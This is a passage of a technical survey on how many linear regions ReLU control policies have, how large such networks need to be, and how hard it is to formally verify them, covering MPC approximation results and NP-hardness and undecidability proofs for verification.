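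The improved lower bound of Serra and colleagues shows that at least one network with two inputs and three layers of width 32 has at least 44 million regions, nearly 10,000 times the predicted number. Trained networks had far fewer regions than this, even when more would have helped. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) reports that networks use fewer regions as the task becomes more complex.

Hanin and Rolnick expect a network with N neurons and d inputs to have, on average, at most about N^d/d! linear pieces over the whole input space, at any depth. For 50 neurons and 5 inputs, that is 2.6 million, close to the exact count for one layer. Dividing the neurons into two layers of 25 raises the maximum possible number of pieces at least 224-fold, but should hardly change the number in a typical network.

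### Regions along a policy's path

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) measured the linear regions of policies in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error from rewards. One might expect this training to create many small regions around the states the policy visits most, to allow finer control there. The researchers used the PPO algorithm to train policies on four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They used 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers, and trained each for two million time steps from five random starts.

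To count regions, they joined successive states with straight segments and found every point where a neuron switched on or off. They divided the number of these points by the length of the path and the number of neurons to get a density. The main results are for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose policy takes 17 inputs.

The number of crossings along a fixed path recorded from the final policy rose by about 50% during training. The density of crossings fell along the paths the policy took at each stage, because path length grew faster than the number of crossings. Paths of random actions had about the same density as the final path, so training had not concentrated pieces where the policy operates. Densities along the fixed path agreed to within 30% across network shapes and were slightly higher for deeper networks. Cohan and colleagues concluded that training mostly adjusts the pieces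 a policy already has.

Most of this held in other settings. A second algorithm, SAC, gave similar results later in training. On LunarLander, a task without a repeating gait, the density along the fixed path again rose gradually, but the density along the current path did not fall. The exception was behaviour cloning, in which a new network learns to imitate the recorded actions of a trained policy. The cloned policies earned similar rewards with the same architectures, but their densities were much lower and did not generally rise during training. Cohan and colleagues suggest that different starting weights may explain part of this. Two policies of the same size and similar performance can therefore differ considerably in their number of pieces.

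An earlier project report, Cohan (2021), *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gives a smaller example, in which a policy with two layers of four neurons controls the acceleration of an object on a line, given its position and velocity. After ten rounds of training, the policy had 14 regions in the part of the state space under study, and the object's path passed through nine of them. In this setting, deeper networks had fewer regions in total than shallow ones with the same number of neurons. The method counted regions by grouping sample points by activation pattern, so it could miss small regions.

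A path is one-dimensional, but a safety proof has to cover a set of states with as many dimensions as the policy has inputs. A HalfCheetah policy with one hidden layer of 64 neurons might cross fewer than a hundred regions along a straight line, but by Zaslavsky's formula it has about 2 quadrillion regions in its 17-dimensional input space. Checking every region would take about 66,000 years at 1,000 linear programs per second. Typical networks have few regions for their depth, but with 17 inputs even a typical count is far too large to enumerate.

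### Why the typical count does not limit the worst case

If random networks of some shape have A regions on average, at most one in a thousand can have more than 1,000A, but such networks may exist. Montúfar and colleagues showed that every region survives a sufficiently small change to the weights, so if a network has many regions, all networks with close enough weights have at least as many. The noise that destroyed the sawtooth was too large for its regions to survive.

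Training also selects weights that suit the task rather than drawing them at random, and a task that requires a rapidly oscillating function requires many pieces. Hanin and Rolnick note that the constants in their theorem are not guaranteed to stay moderate during training. Their evidence that the constants do stay moderate comes from image recognition and small memorization tasks, and the evidence for policies comes mainly from simulated locomotion.

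The closed loop is another exception, because the theorem excludes shared weights. Several steps of the loop form a deeper network that repeats the policy with the same weights each time, so the theorem does not limit how many regions that network has. For example, a loop that applies the tent at every step produces the sawtooth.

### Why a trained policy may need fewer checks

A verifier only has to consider regions that contain allowed inputs. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the number of regions in a local area from the number in the whole input space, which can be far larger. Suppose a policy has five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and only ten of those neurons can change sign within the set under study. The hyperplanes where the other 40 change sign miss the set, so it overlaps at most 638 regions, compared with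 up to 2,369,936 in the whole input space.

A small enough set of inputs may lie within a single linear piece. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary between pieces in MNIST networks. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 100 neurons, that is between 0.004 and 0.015. If a disturbance is smaller than the distance at a given point, every neuron stays in the same state, so verification there needs only one linear program.

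Accounting for the weights can also lower the estimate. Formulas that use only the widths give the same bound for every network of a given shape. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) calculate a tighter bound from features of the trained network. The improvement is largest when some layers are narrow.

When the number of regions is manageable, a program can find them by moving from each region to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, a region of a network with d inputs has on average at most 2d neighbours, or ten with five inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. Yarbrough and colleagues' program explores different parts of the input space in parallel and lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. For a one-layer policy with five inputs, though, a 150-fold increase in speed allows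 less than a threefold increase in width in the same time, because the number of regions grows roughly as the fifth power of the width. Many verifiers instead use branch and bound, which can rule out large groups of regions at once.

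## How large a network a control policy needs

The network size needed can grow quickly for particular functions, such as the sawtooth and the maximum of n numbers, but few controllers resemble either. Approximation theorems apply more widely, because they give a size that is enough for every function of limited steepness. For some control problems, the best policy has a known form, which allows a closer estimate of the size needed.

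### How size grows with the number of inputs

*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) covers functions whose n inputs each lie between 0 and 1 and whose slope is at most 1. It shows how the worst-case error over all such functions and inputs depends on W, the number of weights in the ReLU network approximating them. If the depth is fixed, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to W^(−1/n). If the width is fixed at 2n + 10 and the depth grows, the error shrinks in proportion to W^(−2/n). No ReLU network can improve on the exponent 2/n.

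The fixed-depth network interpolates between the function's values on a grid. In n dimensions, a grid with N points along each axis has N^n points. The network has a block of neurons for each point, and each block produces a small spike centred on its point. Halving the grid spacing halves the error but multiplies the number of blocks by 2^n.

The deep network starts from a coarse grid and then corrects the remaining error. It stores the correction for each patch of the grid as a string of digits in a single weight, and a long, narrow part of the network extracts the digits in turn. Yarotsky also proved that in every network with an exponent above 1/n, the weights have to jump when the target function changes slightly. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so such networks may be hard to find by training.

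The exponent n reflects how many different functions there are. Dividing the unit cube into 5^n cells of side 0.2 and putting a bump of height 0.1 in each, pointing either up or down, gives 2^(5^n) functions with slope at most 1. Any two differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so no network can approximate both with error below 0.1. Each function therefore needs different weights, and the weights must hold at least 5^n bits, one for the direction of each bump.

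| Inputs | Factor by which weights grow when the error halves: fixed depth | The same factor: fixed width | Bits needed for an error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 3,125 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 244 million |
| 17 | 131,072 | 362 | 763 billion |

A policy for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, has 17 inputs. To match the most complicated function of this kind, it would need about 24 billion 32-bit weights. Replacing the network with a lookup table or any other stored rule would not reduce the number of bits needed. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) proved in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* that, for functions of one input, ReLU networks come within a constant factor of the minimum number of bits if the weights' precision suits the network's width and depth. Beyond a certain precision, further digits no longer reduce the error.

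Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, give a bound with explicit constants. For any whole numbers N and L, and any function of n inputs with slope at most λ, some ReLU network has an error of at most

131 λ √n · (N²L² log₃(N + 2))^(−1/n)

at every input. Its width is 3^(n+3) times the larger of N + 2 and n⌊N^(1/n)⌋, and it has 11L + 18 + 2n hidden layers. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, the error depends only on the product of N and L. For a given number of inputs, the network therefore needs about the same number of neurons whether it is wide or deep. The number of weights grows as N²L, though, so a deeper and narrower network needs fewer of them.

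The factor 3^(n+3), which is about 14 million for 12 inputs, comes from bounding the error at every input. Shen and colleagues can replace it with 16 if only the average error matters. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) avoids this exponential growth with a construction whose constants are polynomial in the number of inputs and whose weights stay bounded. It also treats smoother functions, for which the error shrinks as (N²L² log N)^(−s/n), where s measures smoothness. A function with a steadily changing slope has s = 2, which changes the exponent as much as halving the number of inputs would. A policy with creases, where the slope jumps, has only s = 1.

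### Copying a model predictive controller exactly

Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard method in chemical plants, power systems and robotics. At each time step, the controller uses a model of the system to predict the next several steps. It looks for the sequence of actions that best meets its objective within all the limits, applies the first action, and then plans again from the new state. Solving an optimization problem at every step can be too slow for a small processor, so engineers sometimes train a network to imitate the controller.

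If the system is linear, the limits are linear inequalities and the cost function is quadratic, the MPC policy is piecewise linear. Across all states where the best plan reaches the same limits, such as a motor's maximum power, the best action is a single affine function of the state. Each set of limits therefore contributes at most one piece, and a ReLU network can represent the whole policy exactly. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of limits and with the number of steps the controller looks ahead.

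Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, write each output of the policy as the difference of two convex functions. A convex function with r pieces is the maximum of r affine functions. For a policy with n inputs, a network with r hidden layers of width n + 1 can compute this maximum by comparing the affine functions one at a time. A policy with m outputs needs 2m such networks. With two inputs, one output and 115 pieces in each convex function, the two networks would have 690 neurons in total. However, the convex functions may have more pieces than the policy itself, and finding them requires the complete MPC policy.

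Ferlez and Shoukry (2019), in *AReN*, choose the size of the network without first computing the policy. The method relies on the fact that every continuous piecewise-linear function has the form

f(x) = max over i of (min over j in sᵢ of ℓⱼ(x)),

where ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K are the affine functions that appear in its pieces and each sᵢ is a subset of them. The tent, for example, is min(2x, 2 − 2x). The network computes all the affine functions, takes M minimums in parallel and then takes the maximum of the results, using knockout tournaments throughout.

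AReN bounds K by counting the sets of limits that could apply at the same time. For a system with 100 state variables, it produced a bound of more than 300,000 in under an hour and a half. M is at most the number of regions in which the ranking of the affine functions stays the same. The ranking can change wherever two of the functions are equal, so up to K(K − 1)/2 hyperplanes can separate these regions. Ferlez and Shoukry count the regions that only K hyperplanes can form, which makes their bound too low. For 115 affine functions of two inputs, correcting this raises the bound on M from 6,671 to about 21 million, and the size of the network from about 3 million neurons to 10 billion.

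### Approximating the controller without losing its guarantees

A network that approximates an MPC policy can be much smaller than one that copies it exactly, but its errors might push the system past a limit or keep it from settling. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, derived the first explicit width and depth that are enough to prevent both.

Their argument uses the MPC problem's optimal cost v(x) to measure how far the state x is from the target, which they place at the origin. Under the exact policy, v falls by at least c₃|x|² at each step. Li and You show that an error of at most δ₁ in the action can raise the next value of v by at most

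c₄|x|δ₁ + c₅δ₁²,

where c₃, c₄ and c₅ are constants of the system. Far from the target, |x|² outweighs both terms, so v still falls. Close to the target it may not, so the system settles into a small region around the target instead of reaching it exactly. The radius of this region is proportional to δ₁, whereas an earlier analysis could only show that it was proportional to √δ₁.

Even a tiny error could push the network's output past the limits on the action. If the action must lie between −1 and 1, for example, the best action is often exactly 1, which leaves no room for error. Li and You therefore train the network on a slightly altered policy, which replaces each action with the nearest one between −1 + ε and 1 − ε. A network that stays within ε of the altered policy never breaks the original limits. In general, the altered policy is restricted to the set of all actions that would remain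 allowed after any change of size up to ε.

The alteration adds to the error, so ε must be small enough to keep the total error at most δ₁. Let U be the set of allowed actions, D(U) the distance from the origin to its farthest point, and d(U) the radius of the largest ball around the origin that fits inside it. Li and You set ε = δ₁ d(U)/(2D(U)). For actions between −1 and 1, both distances are 1, so ε is half of δ₁.

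Their first theorem combines this with the bound of Shen and colleagues. It applies to any whole numbers N and L such that

N²L² log₃(N + 2) ≥ [524 √(n m) · (D(U)/d(U)) · R · λ/δ₁]^n.

Here

- n is the number of state variables and m the number of components of the action,
- R is the distance from the target to the farthest starting state that the guarantee covers,
- λ is the greatest slope of the MPC policy, and
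- δ₁ is the permitted error, which must not exceed a limit that depends on the system.

The constant 524 is 131 times 4. One factor of 2 comes from enclosing the starting states in a cube of side 2R, and the other from the tightening. If the inequality holds, there is a ReLU network that stays within the limits and brings the system close to the target from every starting state. Its width is m · 3^(n+3) times the larger of N + 2 and n⌊N^(1/n)⌋, and it has 11L + 18 + 2n hidden layers.

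### A bound of 1.6 billion neurons and a network of 24

Li and You apply the theorem to the double integrator, an object that moves along a line. The state is the object's position and velocity, and the action sets its acceleration, between −1 and 1. The MPC controller has a ten-step horizon, and its policy has 115 pieces. The constants are R = 10.95 and λ = 1.412, and the largest error that the theorem permits is δ₁ = 0.007793.

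The expression in square brackets is then about 1.47 million, and its square is 2.16 trillion. With N = 1,000, log₃(1,002) is 6.29, so L² must be at least 2.16 trillion divided by 6.29 million, or about 344,000. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is L = 587. The theorem therefore gives

- a width of 3⁵ · 1,002 = 243,486, and
- a depth of 11 · 587 + 18 + 4 = 6,479 hidden layers.

This network has about 1.6 billion neurons and 384 trillion weights. Other choices of N and L change its shape, but it is still enormous.

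Li and You then trained a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons each and 177 parameters in total. They used mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables, to show that the network was never more than 0.0000143 from the altered policy over all the starting states. Together with the error from the alteration, this gives δ₁ = 0.000905, less than an eighth of the permitted error. The theorem would require about 55,600 hidden layers at a width of 243,486 to guarantee the same accuracy.

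The small network therefore has its own proof that the system converges from every starting state to a region covering 1% of the starting set's area. In 60 simulated runs, the system entered this region within nine steps and then continued to the target.

The gap is so large because the theorem has to cover the most complicated function with the same greatest slope, while the policy is simple, with the action at one of its limits in 72% of the starting set. Many of the 115 pieces may also be irrelevant to the network, since they describe the whole plan of ten actions and, as Karg and Lucia point out, different regions can share a control law. Li and You call their bound conservative and note that smaller networks may also work. The bound is an upper limit on the size needed, so it gives no reason to expect a policy to be large.

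With more state variables, the bound becomes too large to be useful in practice. Li and You's other example is a chain of oscillating masses with 12 state variables and three actions. For this system, N²L² log₃(N + 2) has to be around 10^67, so the product of N and L is about 10^33. The networks they trained had three hidden layers of width 192 and 77,187 parameters each. An exact copy of the policy was not an option, because even listing its pieces is impractical. However, Li and You checked these larger networks only on sampled states and simulated runs, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the network of 24 neurons.

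### Permitting larger errors far from the target

If the system has to settle very close to its target, a uniform error bound requires high accuracy everywhere. Most of that accuracy is unnecessary because the cost v falls by an amount proportional to |x|², so larger errors are acceptable when x is far from the target. Li and You's second theorem permits an error that is constant very near the target, grows in proportion to |x| farther out, and then levels off.

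Li and You multiply the network's output by a factor β(x) that is small near the target, so the network's errors shrink there too. The network must then produce the desired action divided by β(x), which would be a very steep function near the target. They compensate by stretching the inputs in that area, which makes the function flatter. The stretching enlarges the range of inputs only logarithmically, so the required network size grows much more slowly as the target region shrinks.

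For the oscillating masses, reducing the radius of the target region from 0.1 to 0.001 under a uniform error bound raises the right-hand side of the inequality from about 10^80 to 10^104, a factor of 100^12. With the state-dependent error, it rises only from about 10^73 to 10^77.

Li and You also compared the two approaches in trained networks of the same size. With the smaller target region, the system came to rest 0.0009 from the target with the uniform network and 0.00000035 with the scaled one. Away from the target, the scaled network's largest error was 0.18, compared with 0.008 for the uniform network. These errors hardly mattered, since in runs that started near the edge of the starting set, both networks had a control cost less than 0.1% higher than MPC's.

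Scaling complicates verification. The factor β(x) and the stretching involve distances and logarithms, so the complete policy is no longer piecewise linear, and a verifier would have to handle these functions as well as the network.

### Simple environments with complicated best policies

A simple environment does not guarantee a simple policy. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) constructs an environment with one state variable s, between 0 and 1, and two actions. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 does the same but also adds 2^(−H), where H is a whole number. The reward is 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and action 1 carries a small penalty. A reward k steps in the future is weighted by γ^k, where γ = 1 − 1/H.

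In binary, doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left, and the system earns the reward when the first digit is 1. Action 1 also adds 1 to the digit in position H. For example, let H = 4 and s = 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. After three more doublings, the added 1 reaches the first position and earns a reward. That reward is worth γ⁴ = 0.32 now, which is more than the fee of 0.21. If the fifth digit of s had been 1, doubling would have moved it to position 4, and adding 1 would have turned it into 0.

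The best policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the state is 0. This digit alternates between 0 and 1 on 2^(H+1) equal intervals, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, although the rule for each action has at most three pieces. The policy has 32 pieces when H = 4 and about 2.5 · 10^30 when γ = 0.99, which makes H = 100.

Dong and colleagues proved that approximating this policy still takes many pieces. Any piecewise-linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward needs at least on the order of e^(cH)/H pieces, for some constant c > 0. The number of pieces in a network of fixed depth grows only polynomially with its width, so the width would have to grow exponentially with H. A deep network can avoid this for the same reason that it can compute the sawtooth with few neurons. Dong and colleagues tried a deep model that imitates H steps of planning, but found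 it hard to train even in a simple environment.

The example has the same weakness as the sawtooth. With H = 100, the best action depends on the 101st binary digit of the state, which no sensor could measure. A much simpler policy also does fairly well. For the same H and a random starting state, the single-piece policy that always takes action 0 earns an average total of 50, about 74% of the roughly 67.9 that the best policy earns.

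To see whether complicated policies arise without careful design, Dong and colleagues generated random environments with at most four linear pieces for each action and computed the best policy for ten steps in each. In 8.6% of 1,000 fully random environments, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they made the random rules fluctuate more, 68.7% of the best policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

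Dong and colleagues then used DQN to train networks on one environment whose best policy had 765 pieces. DQN learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of each action. Even with one hidden layer of 16,384 neurons and a million training runs, DQN did not find a near-optimal policy. They attribute this to a lack of expressive power. The exact Q-function has about 40,000 pieces, which is too many for this network. But the policy depends only on which action has the higher estimate, and 16,384 neurons are more than enough to represent a function that ranks the actions correctly in every state. The failure may therefore have as much to do with training as with size.

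Planning can make up for a Q-function that is too simple. The controller can use a model of the environment to try every sequence of k further actions and apply the Q-function only to the states where they end. In the constructed environment, the Q-function then needs only 2^(H−k+1) pieces. In the random environment, planning three steps ahead was enough for a near-optimal reward. However, the number of sequences doubles with each step, and a safety proof would have to cover the planner and its model as well as the network.

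### The sizes of trained policies

Dong and colleagues looked for the same problem in more realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid, a robot hand that turns a cube and a collection of robot-arm tasks. They found none in which a sufficiently large network failed to match the best known policy. Planning made learning faster in these tasks but did not improve the final result once the standard algorithm had enough data. This does not prove that small networks are enough, because the best known policy may not be the best possible one, but it provides no evidence that policies commonly need exponentially large networks in practice.

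The trained policies described so far are also small.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a line (Cohan) | 2 | 2 | 8 | Simulation |
| Double integrator (Li and You) | 2 | 3 | 24 | Proof and simulation |
| Oscillating masses (Li and You) | 12 | 3 | 576 | Sampled states and simulation |
| HalfCheetah (Cohan and colleagues) | 17 | 1 to 4 | 32 to 192 | Simulation |

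Some parts of a task need hardly any network at all. Li and You note that close to the target, where the plan does not run up against any limits, the MPC policy is linear. With one action between −1 and 1, a linear rule z = Kx that stops at the limits takes only two neurons, since the clipped value is

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

This two-neuron policy agrees exactly with MPC near the target, although it may perform worse elsewhere.

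A safe policy also does not have to imitate MPC closely. Li and You's proof of convergence requires only that the cost v fall sufficiently at each step, and many policies can satisfy this condition. They suggest training networks on the condition directly, which would leave more freedom to find a simple policy.

Engineers may still choose a larger network than the task requires, because larger networks are easier to train. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, wider Q-networks earned higher rewards, though none came close to the optimum.

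## How width, depth and input dimension affect the difficulty of verification

Trained control policies are often small, and at least one network of 24 neurons has a complete proof that it works. It would be useful to know in advance which networks a verifier can check quickly. Complexity theory studies how checking time grows with network size in the worst case, and whether limiting width, depth or the number of inputs keeps that growth manageable.

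### NP-completeness

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of its input, as n² or n³ does. Some yes-or-no questions have no known efficient algorithm, although a yes is easy to confirm once someone supplies the right evidence. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula such as

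(y₁ or y₂ or y₃) and (not y₁ or y₂ or not y₃).

Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but 100 variables have 2^100 possible assignments.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

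Verifying a network means determining whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. For ReLU networks, this problem is in NP, because a counterexample is a short proof that the answer is yes. The network is safe if the answer is no, but there is no known way to give a short proof of safety for every safe network. A proof of safety may have to rule out exponentially many cases.

### One input for each logical variable

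Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that ReLU verification is NP-complete, by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks with an input for each variable. The tent function t gives a simple translation of this kind. Let every input xᵢ lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let

f(x) = t(x₁) + … + t(xₙ) + the sum over all clauses of ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

Here a, b and c are the clause's three conditions written as numbers, with xᵢ standing for "yᵢ" and 1 − xᵢ for "not yᵢ". A clause adds 1 to the output if all three conditions are false, and nothing if at least one is true. The tents are zero only at 0 and 1, so they penalize inputs between 0 and 1. Without them, setting every input to 1/2 would satisfy every clause.

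For the formula above, f(1, 0, 1) = 1 because the second clause fails, and f(1, 1, 1) = 0 because both clauses hold. In general, f reaches 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a verifier that can determine whether f reaches 0 can solve 3-SAT.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, f is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment, so some clause then has three false conditions. If rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total distance s, then before rounding the clause contributed at least 1 − s and the tents contributed 2s, for a total of at least 1 + s. Even a verifier that can only distinguish 0 from 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

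For n variables and m clauses, this network has one hidden layer of 2n + m neurons. Limiting a network to one hidden layer therefore doesn't make verification easy if the number of inputs is unlimited.

### Narrow networks

A narrow network cannot keep a separate neuron for every variable, so this translation does not apply to it. Verification is easy at width 1. The output of a width-1 network with one input and L hidden layers is monotonic and has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, which an algorithm can calculate one layer at a time.

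In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete at width 4, even with a single input between 0 and 1. They conjecture that verification is already hard at width 2, but the question remains open for widths 2 and 3.

Their network stores all the variables in the digits of one number. In base 4, the i-th digit after the point is 1 if yᵢ is true and 3 if it is false. The assignment true, false, true becomes

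0.131 in base 4 = 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network is continuous. With the digits 1 and 3, a valid number lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if its first digit is 1 and between 3/4 and 1 if it is 3. The network can use the gap from 1/2 to 3/4 to change its answer gradually. The function

lead(x) = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4)

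equals 1 up to x = 1/2, rises across the gap and equals 3 from 3/4 onwards, so it reads the first digit of every valid number. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting lead(x) removes that digit and moves the others one place to the left. For x = 29/64 the result is 116/64 − 1 = 13/16, which is 0.31 in base 4.

The network must read all the digits again for the next clause, so it moves each digit to the end after reading it. The number 0.131 becomes 0.311, then 0.113, then 0.131 again. Alongside x, the network keeps a second number p that records which clauses have failed. At the start of each clause, it replaces p with 3/4 + p/4, which writes a 3 in front of p's digits. When it reads a variable that satisfies the clause, it subtracts 3/4, which turns the 3 into a 0. The table shows these steps for the example formula with the assignment true, false, true.

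| Step | Digit read | x afterwards (base 4) | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start first clause | | 0.131 | 3/4 |
| Read y₁ | 1 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Read y₂ | 3 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Read y₃ | 1 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Start second clause | | 0.131 | 3/4 |
| Read y₁ | 1 | 0.311 | 3/4 |
| Read y₂ | 3 | 0.113 | 3/4 |
| Read y₃ | 1 | 0.131 | 3/4 |

The final value of p is 3/4, or 0.30 in base 4, because the second clause failed and the first did not. For the assignment true, true, true, encoded as 0.111 in base 4, or 21/64, p ends at 0. The network needs one neuron for x, one for p and one for intermediate results, so width 3 is enough if every input is a valid code. Its depth grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses.

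### Rejecting inputs that encode nothing

A verifier has to cover every number between 0 and 1, and most are not valid codes. At x = 5/8, for example, lead(x) is 2, so y₁ is half true. Such inputs could make the output 0 even if no assignment satisfies the formula.

Bournez and colleagues therefore add a test for valid codes. In its ideal form, the test applies a function F once for each variable:

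- If x lies between 1/4 and 1/2, F(x) = 4x − 1.
- If x lies between 3/4 and 1, F(x) = 4x − 3.
- Everywhere else, F(x) = 1.

F removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise outputs 1. Since F(1) = 1, a rejected number stays at 1. For example, the valid code 29/64 goes to 13/16, then 1/4, then 0, while 5/8 goes to 1. After n applications, only the 2^n valid codes give 0. Each application replaces every zero with two that are closer together, so the zeros form a fractal pattern.

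F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the real network replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width ε just below it. The ramps let some invalid numbers through. With three variables, for example, the point 1/4 − 5ε/16 goes to 5/16, then 1/4, then 0. But every such point lies within ε of a code (here 0.100) that is valid except that it may end in zeros. Another part of the network replaces trailing zeros with ones, so it treats the point almost exactly like 0.111, which is a real assignment. If no assignment satisfies the formula, 0.111 doesn't either, and the clause check reports a failure.

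The word "almost" requires a very small ε, because later layers can magnify a difference enormously. The paper sets

ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)

for n variables and m clauses. In the example, ε is 4^−26, or about 2 · 10^−16. The network carries the result of the validity test through all the clause checks in a fourth neuron and adds it to the number of failed clauses at the end. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 at its code. Otherwise the output is at least 1/2 for every input. At width 3 there is no room for the extra neuron, which is why that case is still open.

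This proof depends on exact arithmetic. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, ε has about 481,000 binary digits after the point. The theorem still holds because that number is polynomial, but a standard double-precision number has only 53 significant binary digits, enough for the codes of 26 variables. A network with a single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible input values, so a program could test them all. Five such inputs have 2^160 combinations, so testing them all is impractical for most policies.

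### Running a narrow network in a loop

A month later, in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues considered a network of width 4 whose four outputs become its next four inputs. They used it to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program. The four numbers hold

- the tape to the left of the machine's current position,
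- the machine's internal state and the tape to the right,
- intermediate results, and
- a warning flag.

The tape again uses the digits 1 and 3, and the network carries out one step of the machine in a fixed number of passes. Before using a digit, the network checks it with a function that is 0 at 1 and 3 and positive below 1 and strictly between 1 and 3. The flag keeps the largest value this function has produced so far, so once it is positive, it can never return to 0. The verification query can therefore start from an ordinary box of states and count a trajectory as unsafe only if it ends in a certain machine state with the flag still at 0.

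How hard it is to decide whether the loop ever reaches an unsafe state depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- If the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete. A starting state is short evidence, since one can run the loop and watch it fail.
- If the limit is written as an ordinary number, one more digit allows ten times as many steps, and the question becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence and the time to check it may be exponentially long. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem, whether or not efficient algorithms exist for NP.
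- With no limit, the question is undecidable. An algorithm that answered it for every loop could also tell whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

For a closed loop, the repeated network represents the policy and its environment together. A simple way to build the loop in the proof is to have the environment take the policy's output as its next state. So even when systems have only four state variables and a policy of width 4, no general method can settle safety over unlimited time for all of them.

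Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for every loop. It does not make any particular controller impossible to verify, and many loops have a short safety proof. For example, if a loop applies the tent map, one check shows that the state never leaves the interval from 0 to 1.

The loops in the proof also need perfect precision. Moving the tape multiplies one of the numbers by 4, so a rounding error of 2^−52 can grow to 1 after 26 moves in the same direction. For states near a valid code, the theorem guarantees only the behaviour of the flag, and the state of a real system with sensor noise or disturbances would soon stop encoding the tape correctly. Engineers usually want differences between states to shrink instead. Bournez and colleagues believe that loops that never magnify differences avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases when the number of steps is limited, but have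 not proved it.

### Few inputs and few layers

A verifier can also list the network's linear regions and solve a linear program in each. For width n, d inputs and k hidden layers, this takes about n^(kd) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the problem. If d and k are fixed, the number of steps is polynomial in the width. But the exponent grows with both d and k, and for width 50, five inputs and three hidden layers, n^(kd) is about 3 · 10^25.

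A much better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. Problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. The algorithm's running time may still grow rapidly with d, but the power of n stays the same. For example, with 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer (n = 1,000) and ten inputs (d = 10), n^d is 10^30, whereas 2^d · n² is about a billion.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) showed that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm, even with one hidden layer. The proof starts from a graph in which each node has one of d colours, and the problem of deciding whether it has a clique with one node of each colour, meaning that every two of these nodes are connected. The network has one input per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour.

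Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The network adds one point to its output for each input that equals the number of a node of that input's colour, and one for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of two connected nodes. Every pair of these numbers has a different sum, so the sum identifies the connection. If nodes 1, 4 and 13 are all connected to each other, the input (1, 4, 13) scores three points for the nodes and three for the connections. If the graph has no such clique, no input scores more than five. The scores fall off steeply around each number, so values in between cannot push the total above five without a clique. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever exceeds 5 can therefore solve the clique problem.

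The lower bound on running time assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. If the hypothesis holds, the running time of every algorithm for verifying networks of a fixed depth has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d. An exponent of d/3 might be possible, but not √d. Listing regions is therefore close to the best that any method can guarantee. The bound only describes growth as d increases, so it doesn't rule out a much faster algorithm for a particular d, such as five.

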